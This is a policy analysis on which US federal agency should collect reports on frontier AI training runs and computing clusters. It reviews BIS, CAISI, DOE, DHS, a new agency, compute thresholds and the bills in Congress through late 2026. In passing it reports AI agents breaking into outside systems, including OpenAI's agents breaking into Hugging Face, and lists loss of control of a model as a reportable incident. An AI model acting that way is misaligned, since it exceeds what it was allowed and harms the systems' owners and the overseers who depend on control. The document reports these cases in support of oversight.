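# Which federal agency should collect reports on frontier AI compute and training runs?

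## What would be reported, and what would the agency have to do?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train them by running very large computations on tens of thousands of specialised chips. Since 2023, American officials and legislators have proposed requiring these companies, and the operators of the data centers they use, to report the largest computations to the federal government. A statute creating this requirement would have to name an agency to write the reporting rules, receive and check the reports, and enforce the requirement.

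There are five main candidates. Two are in the Commerce Department. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a testing center that began as the AI Safety Institute and took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards but does not regulate. The third candidate, the Department of Energy (DOE), oversees the national laboratories and the nuclear weapons stockpile. The fourth, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), contains the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The fifth would be a new independent agency outside the cabinet departments, whose heads Congress would try to stop the president from firing at will.

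### Training runs, clusters and operations

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. The model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which start out close to random. During the run, chips repeatedly pass batches of text or other data through the model, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce that error. The chips do this through multiplications and additions. Each one counts as an operation (FLOP, for floating-point operation), and the total number of operations is the standard measure of a run's size. As a rule of thumb, training a conventional language model takes six operations per weight for every token, or word fragment, of training data. Training a model with a trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or roughly 10^26.

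A computing cluster is a large group of AI chips networked so that they can work on one training run. Its size is the maximum number of operations it could perform per second, while the size of a training run is the total number of operations it uses. A reporting rule can set a threshold for either measure or both.

The figures in most American proposals go back to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. One provision concerned foreign customers of American cloud companies (Federal Register, 2023). Until the Secretary of Commerce chose other criteria, it applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and were trained on a cluster in a single data center, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. When BIS proposed a reporting rule for domestic developers in 2024, it kept the 10^26 and 10^20 figures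 but raised the networking speed to 300 gigabits per second, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

Governments look at compute mainly because they can see it early. A developer has to obtain chips, a building and a power supply before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. Compute can also be counted, and developers who used more of it have generally produced more capable systems. But it is a crude measure of danger. Better methods produce more ability from the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated, and a small model trained on biological data could be more hazardous than a large one trained on novels. It seems fairest to use a compute threshold to choose whom to watch, and to judge the risk afterwards.

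### One developer's report

Suppose a developer has a cluster of 120,000 chips, each capable of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second. Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, is rated at roughly that speed for 16-bit numbers. Newer chips are several times faster, so a developer would need fewer of them to match this cluster's speed.

- Peak rate: 120,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 ≈ 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second.
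- Useful rate, at 40% of peak: about 4.8 × 10^19 operations per second. (Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another.)
- Time to reach 10^26 operations: 10^26 ÷ (4.8 × 10^19) ≈ 2.1 million seconds, or about 24 days.

The developer is over both thresholds and must file a report. The report would probably cover what the 2023 order required, which BIS restated in the Federal Register (2024). The developer would describe its current and planned training and the physical and cyber defenses around it. It would also report who owns and holds the model's weights and how they protect them. Finally, it would give the results of red-team tests, in which people try to draw dangerous behavior out of the model, and the location and total computing power of each cluster.

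The agency has to define its terms before anyone can file, and small differences in the definitions can change what must be reported. The H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If the rule doesn't specify a precision, the threshold for a reportable cluster could be about 100,000 of these chips or about 50,000. A developer that stopped at 100,000 chips would have a 16-bit peak of 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second, just below the cluster threshold, and would still pass 10^26 operations in 29 days. The 2023 provision on foreign customers applied only when both thresholds were met, so it would not have covered that run. The agency would also have to decide whether later rounds of training count toward the first, and how to treat a run split between two data centers. Engineers who have trained large models and lawyers who have written rules would need to write these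 definitions together and revisit them every year or two.

Next the agency must find out who should be filing. A company that buys 120,000 top-end chips is easy to identify because it spends billions of dollars. Rented clusters are harder to trace, since the cloud operator owns the machines but the customer runs the training, and that customer may be a subsidiary or a foreign firm buying through a reseller. The 2023 order addressed foreign customers by having cloud companies report the customer's identity and the existence of the run, including runs sold through foreign resellers. This work is closer to market intelligence than to computer science, because the agency must know who sells chips, who leases data centers full of them, and who is behind each lease.

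The agency would have to keep the reports secure, because a thief could use them to learn where model weights are stored and how they are protected. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warned that sensitive model details concentrated in federal systems under the current voluntary scheme may attract malicious actors. The agency would need secure networks, staff with security clearances, and a law exempting the reports from public-records requests.

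Checking the report is probably the most demanding job, but other companies also hold records that bear on a large training run. The chip seller has a record of delivering 120,000 chips. At about 700 watts each, the chips draw 84 megawatts before cooling and networking, and the utility meters the site's power use. If the developer rented the cluster, the cloud company's bills show about 70 million chip-hours for the 24 days. Suppose the developer reported only 5 × 10^25 operations. That would imply 20% use of the chips, which is possible but poor, and an auditor would ask what the chips were doing the rest of the time. The developer may have a legitimate explanation, because the same chips can serve a model to customers. For the same reason, neither a power bill nor a delivery record proves that anyone was training. The agency therefore needs people who can reconcile engineering logs with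 commercial records, and legal power to demand those records from third parties.

Interpreting a verified report involves comparing the run with earlier ones, judging whether the red-team tests were any good, and deciding whether, say, a model's help with a biological protocol goes beyond what a textbook offers. Some of the knowledge this requires is classified, and other agencies hold much of it. The administering agency must therefore get the relevant part of a report to a weapons laboratory or an intelligence agency, under agreed terms and without letting copies spread. A 24-day run can also begin and end between two quarterly filings, which is presumably why the 2024 proposal also covered activity planned for the following six months.

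Finally, the agency would have to deal with developers that file no report or a false one. It needs investigators, litigators and penalties large enough to matter to a company spending billions on one cluster. According to *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, a note by the law firm Hinckley Allen, BIS expected its rule to reach only a small number of "well-resourced technology companies", and those that failed to comply could face civil and criminal penalties.

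The agency would have few filers, so it would not need a mass intake system like a tax authority's, and a few dozen good staff could know every filer by name. The filers would also be rich, and compliance would cost them very little compared with their chips. But one missing report could omit a large share of the activity the agency was set up to track, and every filer could afford to fight a penalty in court for years while complaining to the White House.

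### Four criteria

Technical capacity is the ability to define what must be reported and to check and interpret the reports. The main evidence of it is staff who have trained or measured large models, pay high enough to keep them, access to large computers, and completed evaluations. A mandate or a plan to hire is weak evidence.

To judge how well an agency would protect secrets, one can check whether a statute exempts filings from disclosure and punishes officials who leak them. One can also assess the agency's security in practice from its cleared staff, classified networks and history of breaches, including how quickly it noticed them.

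An agency's enforcement culture is how it usually treats those it oversees, which can range from seeking voluntary cooperation to conducting inspections and imposing penalties. Its statutory powers are a poor guide to this culture because agencies leave powers unused. Better evidence is the number of inspections, subpoenas and fines, the size of the companies involved, and how long the cases took. An agency whose other programs depend on companies volunteering has a reason to be lenient with them.

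Political exposure means how easily a president, a cabinet secretary, Congress or the industry can redirect, silence or cut the funding of the agency. Some of this is ordinary democratic control, which any agency should be subject to. The evidence includes the rules for dismissing the agency's head, where its money comes from, and what happened when its work became inconvenient. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, and that days later its staff removed the announcement from NIST's website on unexplained instructions. Pressure can also come from the companies that file reports. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna Brockman, together gave $25 million in 2025 to a political action committee aligned with President Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump,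 AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report. The donation doesn't prove influence over any agency, but it indicates how high in government a company of this kind can seek a hearing.

The criteria can conflict. In the spring 2026 dispute that The Next Web covered, national security officials wanted intelligence agencies, which are practised at keeping secrets, to evaluate frontier models. Commerce officials replied that companies would then stop cooperating voluntarily. A legal duty to report would weaken that objection but not remove it, because an agency learns more from a company that willingly answers follow-up questions.

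### The law in December 2026

No federal statute requires developers to report training runs or clusters, though bills before Congress would. Some states and the European Union have their own reporting laws. The first federal attempt relied on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked on January 20, 2025, before BIS had finalized its proposed rule.

Executive Order 14409, the replacement Trump signed on June 2, 2026, neither gives CAISI a formal mandate nor creates reporting requirements for companies building the most powerful systems. A May draft would have done both, The Next Web reported. Trump cancelled its signing on May 21, saying he worried that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology."

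The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is more about hacking than compute. It sets no threshold in operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence and codebreaking arm, decides which models are "covered frontier models" after a classified assessment of their cyber abilities. Developers may then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under another clause, the frontier-model section cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. That clause does not mention reporting, but the order does not require reporting either, so the developer with 120,000 chips could complete its 24-day run without telling any agency.

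The order puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of the work on frontier models and gives Commerce a consulting role through the director of NIST. It does not name CAISI, BIS or DOE, although it leaves room for "other agencies, as appropriate". The Treasury also leads a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and CISA issues directives to protect civilian federal systems. A presidential memorandum on national security, issued three days later, has the Secretary of Energy and several defense and intelligence officials work with industry on data center security, according to the Congressional Research Service. Among the five candidates, only DHS has a leading part in the order, through CISA, and that part reflects CISA's work in cyber defense. The order is weak evidence about who should collect compute reports, because it gives nobody that task.

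Outsiders cannot easily establish how the voluntary scheme works in practice. The White House finalized the framework in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its allies, asked the president to publish it. By mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described a "de facto" licensing system and noted that outsiders still could not tell which models it covered. There is some evidence that the scheme is not purely voluntary, since the Congressional Research Service mentioned that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities.

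A second voluntary measure followed on September 29, 2026, when Trump and six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that receives reports from all three. Under the accord, these reports go only to the board, not to any federal agency. Microsoft and Amazon, which operate some of the largest clusters in the country, did not sign.

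Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text allows for later legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Five days later, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force that is to consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organizations (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

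### The case against any federal duty

The administration holds that the country needs no mandatory scheme. The White House's fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the removal of onerous regulation as a condition of American leadership in AI. The vice president favored working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. On this view, the companies already share the important information faster than a rule could require, and a formal duty would make them less candid and more reliant on lawyers. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the latitude that innovation needs, including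 innovation in safety. Another argument for this position is that a compute threshold is only a rough guide to danger, so the NSA's approach of measuring dangerous abilities directly is in principle better targeted.

The argument that regulation burdens companies seems weak against reporting in particular. Industry's complaint about the June order was that a longer review period would have slowed product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's note for universities, *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Filing a report does not delay a release, and the companies already have most of the information. Opponents can fairly answer that reporting tends to be the first step toward licensing, but that is more a prediction about later Congresses than an objection to the reporting duty itself.

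The argument from cooperation is better, but it holds only while everyone cooperates. The Congressional Research Service noted that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short. Robin Jia, a computer scientist also at the University of Southern California, expressed doubt to Rugaber and colleagues that self-policing deserves so much faith, citing the companies' recent disclosures that their models had broken into outside systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also calls for verifiable evidence instead of faith in institutions. However well the NSA tests a finished model, the test reveals nothing about a cluster whose owner has not reported it.

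The security objection is the hardest to answer in general terms. A federal file on where every frontier model's weights are stored and how their owners protect them would be worth stealing. Whether having this file makes the government safer depends largely on which agency keeps it.

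## Which agencies do the bills in Congress name?

Members of Congress have been proposing offices to oversee frontier AI since 2023, and most of their proposals put the office in the Commerce Department. None has become law. Most use the size of a training run only to decide which companies the law would cover, and then require those companies to give the government safety plans, incident reports or test results. Such a law could still leave the government without a list of large training runs and clusters.

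### Proposals from 2023 to 2025

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a one-page framework proposing an independent oversight body. It would license companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The companies would register information about their models, test them before release and report harmful incidents, and the body could audit the companies. Its staff would follow strict conflict-of-interest rules because the senators worried about capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. The framework did not cover how the body's leaders would be chosen, what it would cost or how it would hire. It also set no threshold in computing operations, so a developer could not have used it to tell whether a particular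 training run was covered.

In April 2024 another group of senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, issued a framework on extreme AI risks that compared four options: a coordinating body drawn from several agencies, the Commerce Department, DOE, and a new agency. For Commerce they pointed to NIST and BIS, and for DOE to the national laboratories. They also proposed something close to a compute reporting regime, in which companies selling or renting large amounts of AI hardware would report big purchases and uses, and developers would notify the government before training a frontier model.

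That December, the group and Maggie Hassan turned the group's framework into a bill and chose Commerce. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S.5616) would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office there, under a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Safety. The White House would have nominated the under secretary, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. The office's mission would have been national security, particularly keeping foreign adversaries from using frontier models to cause extreme harm, for example with chemical or biological weapons.

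Section 5 of the bill would have put frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power under one office, which could have checked developers' reports against the records of chip sellers and cloud operators. Of the federal bills so far, this one seems the best suited to collecting reports on compute. But its sponsors introduced it on December 19, 2024, and it expired when that Congress ended fifteen days later.

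In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S.2938), this time choosing DOE over an independent body. The Secretary of Energy would have 90 days to start a testing program for models trained on more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part before deploying such a model and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Those that deployed a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. The Secretary would also send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within about a year, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

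The 2025 bill would give DOE far more access to a model than a quarterly form could. But it would not require developers to announce a run when it starts, and it would place no obligations on companies that only rent out clusters. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that in mid-September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill of theirs.

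### Two plans for the testing center in June 2026

In June 2026, two House texts proposed to give CAISI, which had no statute of its own, a permanent legal basis. Both came from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. He wrote the first, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It was a discussion draft, which members circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. The *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Trahan's office places CAISI within the Commerce Department, under a director whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints. CAISI would write voluntary guidelines and standards on AI security, and its director would also run most of the draft's mandatory scheme for frontier developers.

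The draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. It would also have let CAISI pay technical experts more than the ordinary federal scale allows and charge fees for a fairly wide range of its work. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have had to provide the money in separate appropriations acts. Even so, no other House text in this series described in as much detail how the office would fund its work and recruit qualified staff.

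DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traces the draft's clauses establishing CAISI to the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, a bipartisan bill that senators first introduced in 2024. One of its original sponsors was Maria Cantwell of Washington, who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee.

Obernolte's other text was the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), which the House Science Committee approved on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The text before the House Science Committee (2026) gives the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the under secretary who runs NIST, 60 days to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST. It also provides for a study of moving the center. The bill would make CAISI's work permanent but leave it in an agency that does not regulate,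 one layer further from the Secretary than the discussion draft would place it.

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

The discussion draft ran to nearly 300 pages and drew heavy criticism because it would have overridden many state laws. Obernolte replaced it on July 23 with a much shorter bill, H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors, including Trahan and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does not mention CAISI. It gives almost all the work to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, "who shall be appointed by the Secretary". The bill mentions the office only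 in that clause, in a list of definitions, and has no section establishing it, no authorization of money and no special hiring authority.

It is unusual for the commerce secretary to appoint an under secretary, since the president nominates the department's others and the Senate votes on them. The method is probably lawful, because the Constitution allows Congress to let department heads appoint officials who work under their supervision. It would also be quick, which would help in meeting the bill's deadlines. But senators would have no chance to question the candidate or extract promises about how the office would treat companies, and the under secretary would owe the job entirely to the secretary.

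The bill sorts companies into tiers. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer has also taken in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a very large one the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. The under secretary would receive:

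- from every frontier developer, a report on any critical safety incident, such as stolen weights or loss of control of a model, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred;
- from large developers, a summary of the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally, normally every three months;
- from large developers, a yearly outside audit of whether they follow their published safety framework, and a yearly registration statement;
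- from verification organizations that the under secretary licenses, and that very large developers must hire, an assessment of each developer's safeguards at least every six months.

None of these is a report on a training run or a cluster. The registration statement covers the company's names, offices, main owners and contact people, but not its chips, data centers or the operations it has used.

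Suppose the developer in the earlier example, with 120,000 chips and a 24-day run, is new to frontier training, already meets the financial tests for a large developer, and starts the run after the bill's first year in force. It would have 90 days from first qualifying to file a registration statement, so the run would end 66 days before the statement was due, and the statement would not mention the run. If the developer then released the model, it would have to publish a report on the model's uses and risks, but the bill does not list compute among that report's contents. A cloud company that had rented out the chips would not have to file anything.

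Whether a company is a frontier developer depends on how many operations it has used, but the under secretary would have no regular source for that information except the company. The revenue test creates a second gap, because a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing would stay below the large tier, however big its cluster, unless an affiliate's revenue put it over the threshold. It would have to report incidents and publish information at release, but not register, undergo an audit or file quarterly summaries.

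The under secretary must also review the compute threshold at least every two years, considering better algorithms, better hardware and the changing cost of training. This review is hard to do well without data on actual training runs. The bill lets the under secretary only raise the threshold, although more efficient training is a reason to lower it.

#### Powers, deadlines and money

Within 180 days of enactment, the office would have to set up confidential channels for incident and risk reports and issue three sets of regulations, on safety frameworks, on licensing verifiers, and on which changes to a model or framework count as major. It would have to publish a draft of each set and consider public comments before issuing it. BIS, an established agency with rule-writing staff, had not finished its much narrower compute reporting rule more than four months after proposing it. A new office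 that must first find a head, staff and secure computers would probably miss the deadline.

Fees would not help much, because the bill has large developers pay only enough to cover the cost of the registration scheme, a public list of perhaps a dozen companies. To review incidents and license verifiers, the office would depend on whatever Congress appropriated or the Secretary found elsewhere in the department. The bill would give the office broadly the same work as the June draft would have, but with far fewer resources.

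The under secretary also could not take a company to court. The Attorney General would sue for penalties, and state attorneys general who opt in to receive reports could do so too. Most violations carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Failing to register carries $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million for a full year, which is less than half a percent of the $1 billion a developer must have spent to count as large. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction, which a company would have more reason to fear.

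The strongest power belongs to the Secretary of Commerce. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill from Trahan's office, the Secretary could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order would last 90, and the Secretary would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the same grounds.

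That last rule could cause problems within the Commerce Department. Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that Commerce told Anthropic in June 2026 that it needed export licenses for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards. If the FRONTIER Act had been in force, Anthropic's lawyers could have argued that this demand was in effect an emergency order.

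#### The argument for a small office

There is a case for keeping the office small. Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the technology think tank Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill unusually promising. On this view, the government can license private verifiers, read their reports and step in only when a risk is imminent, rather than employ hundreds of model testers itself. Specialist firms can pay market salaries and update their methods faster than an agency can change a regulation.

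The argument is reasonable for judging safety plans, but the office would still need experts to judge the verifiers. The under secretary must find every element of an applicant's testing plan adequate before granting a license, and must revoke the license if technology makes the methods obsolete. The model fits compute reporting less well, because a verifier sees only the company that hired it and the bill gives the under secretary no power to collect the commercial records that would reveal other companies.

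Trahan's office presents the bill as a full framework, and several of its problems look like the result of hasty drafting. The clauses on updating the threshold cite lettered subsections of the definitions, but the definitions are in numbered paragraphs. One clause requires developers to send the under secretary unredacted copies of whatever they publish with redactions, while another offers access only to a redacted audit report. A committee could easily fix these problems. According to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026), Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pushing in late August for a September committee session to amend the bill, and wanted to add language on containing models after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

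### The bills of autumn 2026

Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revision replaces the one-line provision for an under secretary with an Office of AI Security in Commerce, led by a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary. An assistant secretary ranks below an under secretary, but this one would have an office established in law and would have to answer senators' questions before starting. Confirmation takes time, so an acting official might well write the first rules.

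Two more proposals followed within about two weeks. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the two with Trahan's revision and finds the same basic structure in all three. A new regulator in Commerce would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. None of the three would override stronger state laws, whereas the July FRONTIER text would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting.

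The bills would give regulators quite different jobs. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues describe Trahan's revision as the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards.

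These differences affect what the regulator would learn about compute. If approval were required before release, companies would apply after training, so the regulator would learn about a run from the application only once it was over, and a company might never apply for a model it kept for internal use. Evaluators working inside a company could notice a large run as it began, but only at companies the government already knew about. The SAFE AI Act's cap on the growth of capabilities would be hard to enforce without some measure of training, so regular compute reports are most needed in practice under that bill.

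According to Mills, the American AI Security Act, introduced on September 18, also contains a mandatory requirement, whereas the president's June order sets out a voluntary framework.

| Proposal | Office and head | Main power over developers | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework, 2023 | Independent oversight body | Licensing and audits | Outline only |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, 2024 | AI Safety Review Office in Commerce; under secretary, White House nominee | Oversight of models, chips and cloud computing | Expired January 2025 |
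| AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Testing program in DOE, under the Secretary of Energy | Mandatory testing before deployment | Not enacted |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | CAISI in Commerce; the Secretary appoints its director | Rules for safety frameworks and outside verifiers | Draft that the FRONTIER Act replaced |
| AI Security and Innovation Act, June 2026 | Center in NIST, under the head of NIST | None comparable; a testing center | Through House Science Committee |
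| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Under secretary in Commerce; the Secretary appoints | Incident reports, audits, emergency orders | Introduced; under revision |
| FRONTIER Act, November 2026 revision | Office of AI Security in Commerce; Senate-confirmed assistant secretary | Evaluations; blocking dangerous models | Summary released November 19 |
| MONITOR Act, late 2026 | New regulator in Commerce | Approval before release | Introduced |
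| SAFE AI Act, late 2026 | New regulator in Commerce | Evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft |

### Why Commerce comes up so often

Committee jurisdiction partly explains which agencies the bills name. Each committee of Congress controls certain subjects and agencies, and members usually draft bills that their own committees can handle. The House Energy and Commerce Committee has authority over interstate and foreign commerce, and the House Science Committee oversees NIST. Obernolte sits on both, and in the summer of 2026 he put forward a bill suited to each. One proposes a center inside NIST and went through the Science Committee. The other proposes a regulator outside NIST and repeatedly uses the phrase "interstate or foreign commerce" in its definitions. That phrase also supports Congress's constitutional power to pass the law, so it doesn't prove that he was writing for Energy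 and Commerce. But the July bill sends its yearly reports on the verification market to the Senate Commerce Committee and to House Energy and Commerce, as Trahan's office notes, and Trahan sits on the House committee.

Committee jurisdiction may also explain why no bill in the table assigns the reports to BIS, although BIS drafted the only federal rule on compute reporting. The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee oversee export controls, so a sponsor who named BIS would risk handing much of the bill to members who had not worked on it.

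Committee membership cannot be the whole explanation, though. Of the five senators behind the 2024 bill, only Moran sat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and the group considered DOE and a new agency before settling on Commerce. Schiff, who is not on that committee, and Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, who are not on House Energy and Commerce, also chose the department.

Existing expertise is a good explanation for the June proposals, which build directly on CAISI, and for the 2024 bill, whose sponsors had pointed to NIST and BIS. It doesn't fit the July FRONTIER text well, because a sponsor who valued Commerce for its testing center would be unlikely to leave the center out and start an unfunded office beside it. Members may have lost confidence in CAISI over the summer, but that would also weaken the expertise argument for choosing Commerce.

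There is less evidence on what industry prefers. In October 2024, more than 60 companies, nonprofits and universities, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to write CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, into law. Their request is good evidence that leading developers like having a voluntary testing center in Commerce, which mainly promotes American industry, but it is little evidence of whether they would want a licensing regulator there. The MONITOR Act would create such a regulator, and Schiff seems unlikely to have picked the department to please the companies that would need licenses.

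Habit probably explains much of the rest. Executive Order 14110 had developers report to Commerce in 2023, the Safety Institute opened there soon afterwards, and drafters have borrowed from one another ever since. The CAISI clauses of the June 2026 draft came from a bill two years older, and the FRONTIER Act then reused much of the draft's framework but put a different official in charge. Adding an office to an existing department is also easier than founding an agency, because the department already has lawyers, buildings and a budget line. These are decent practical reasons, but apart from the 2024 framework there is little sign that anyone in Congress compared how well the candidate agencies would collect compute reports.

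### The next Congress

Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Control of Congress also changes that month. Committee chairs decide which bills get hearings and votes, so a change of majority matters more to these proposals than how many cosponsors they have now.

Democratic chairs would probably start from the autumn bills, which leave stronger state laws in place. They might also keep Trahan's requirement of Senate confirmation, because otherwise President Trump's commerce secretary would pick the official alone. Distrust of the administration could also revive interest in an independent agency. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published an AI framework in October 2026. She was an early sponsor of a statute for CAISI, and her committee has a strong incentive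 to keep the subject in a department it oversees.

Senators disagree about whether to create a select committee on AI, and the outcome could make bills less likely to name the Commerce Department. Some select committees, such as the one on intelligence, can send bills to the Senate floor, while others can only hold hearings and investigate. An AI committee with power over legislation could assign compute reporting to DOE, DHS or a new agency without giving up any of its own authority. If the AI committee could only investigate, the Commerce Committee would keep control of the bills.

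Any reporting law that passes before 2029 will almost certainly need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. It will probably also need President Trump's signature, since overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. His appointees would run the office if it were in the Commerce Department.

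## Could the Bureau of Industry and Security do the job?

BIS is the only candidate that has already required companies to report on frontier AI training. It knows the chip trade well and has fined some very large technology companies, but it has much less experience with how developers train and test models. Twice in 2026, it implemented AI policies that officials outside the bureau had largely shaped.

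### The 2024 survey and the proposed rule

BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Section 705 allows the president to demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect premises and records, and take sworn testimony. One permitted use is studying whether American industry can supply the military. A 2012 executive order delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS.

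President Biden's October 2023 order told Commerce to use the power on AI developers. BIS issued a mandatory survey 88 days later, on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing or planning the models the order covered, according to its later proposal in the Federal Register. That was quick for a federal agency. BIS already had the legal power, an approved survey format and staff who ran similar surveys. It has not published the companies' names or answers, so outsiders cannot judge how much it learned.

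In September 2024 BIS proposed to replace the one-off survey with quarterly reporting. A company would have had to notify BIS of either a training run above 10^26 operations or a cluster above 10^20 operations per second. The developer in the earlier example, which stopped at 100,000 chips, just under the cluster threshold, would still have had to report its run. The proposal also counted fine-tuning as training and counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations.

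The procedure had several steps:

- By April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, the company would email BIS a notice of what it planned for the next six months.
- BIS would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
- If the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct them. It would have seven days to answer any follow-up questions.
- A company with nothing new to report would confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing.

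The questions had to cover training plans, security, control of the weights and red-team results, and BIS could add others.

Suppose the developer planned to start its 24-day run on May 1. It would notify BIS by April 15, and if BIS sent questions the next day, the answers would be due on May 16, nine days before the run ended. If the developer instead decided on April 20 to start at once, BIS might not hear about the run until July 15, two months after it ended. Developers usually plan runs of this size well in advance, but BIS would have found it hard to prove when a company made its plan.

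BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that all new filers together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. With 15 filers, that is about 330 hours each, or two weeks of one employee's time per quarter.

Trade associations objected that four reports a year were too many, that the definition of a covered model was vague, and that BIS could keep adding questions. They also asked how BIS would protect the answers. BIS had itself called the information "extremely sensitive" and invited suggestions on how to collect and store it, though its draft had companies send the first notice by ordinary email.

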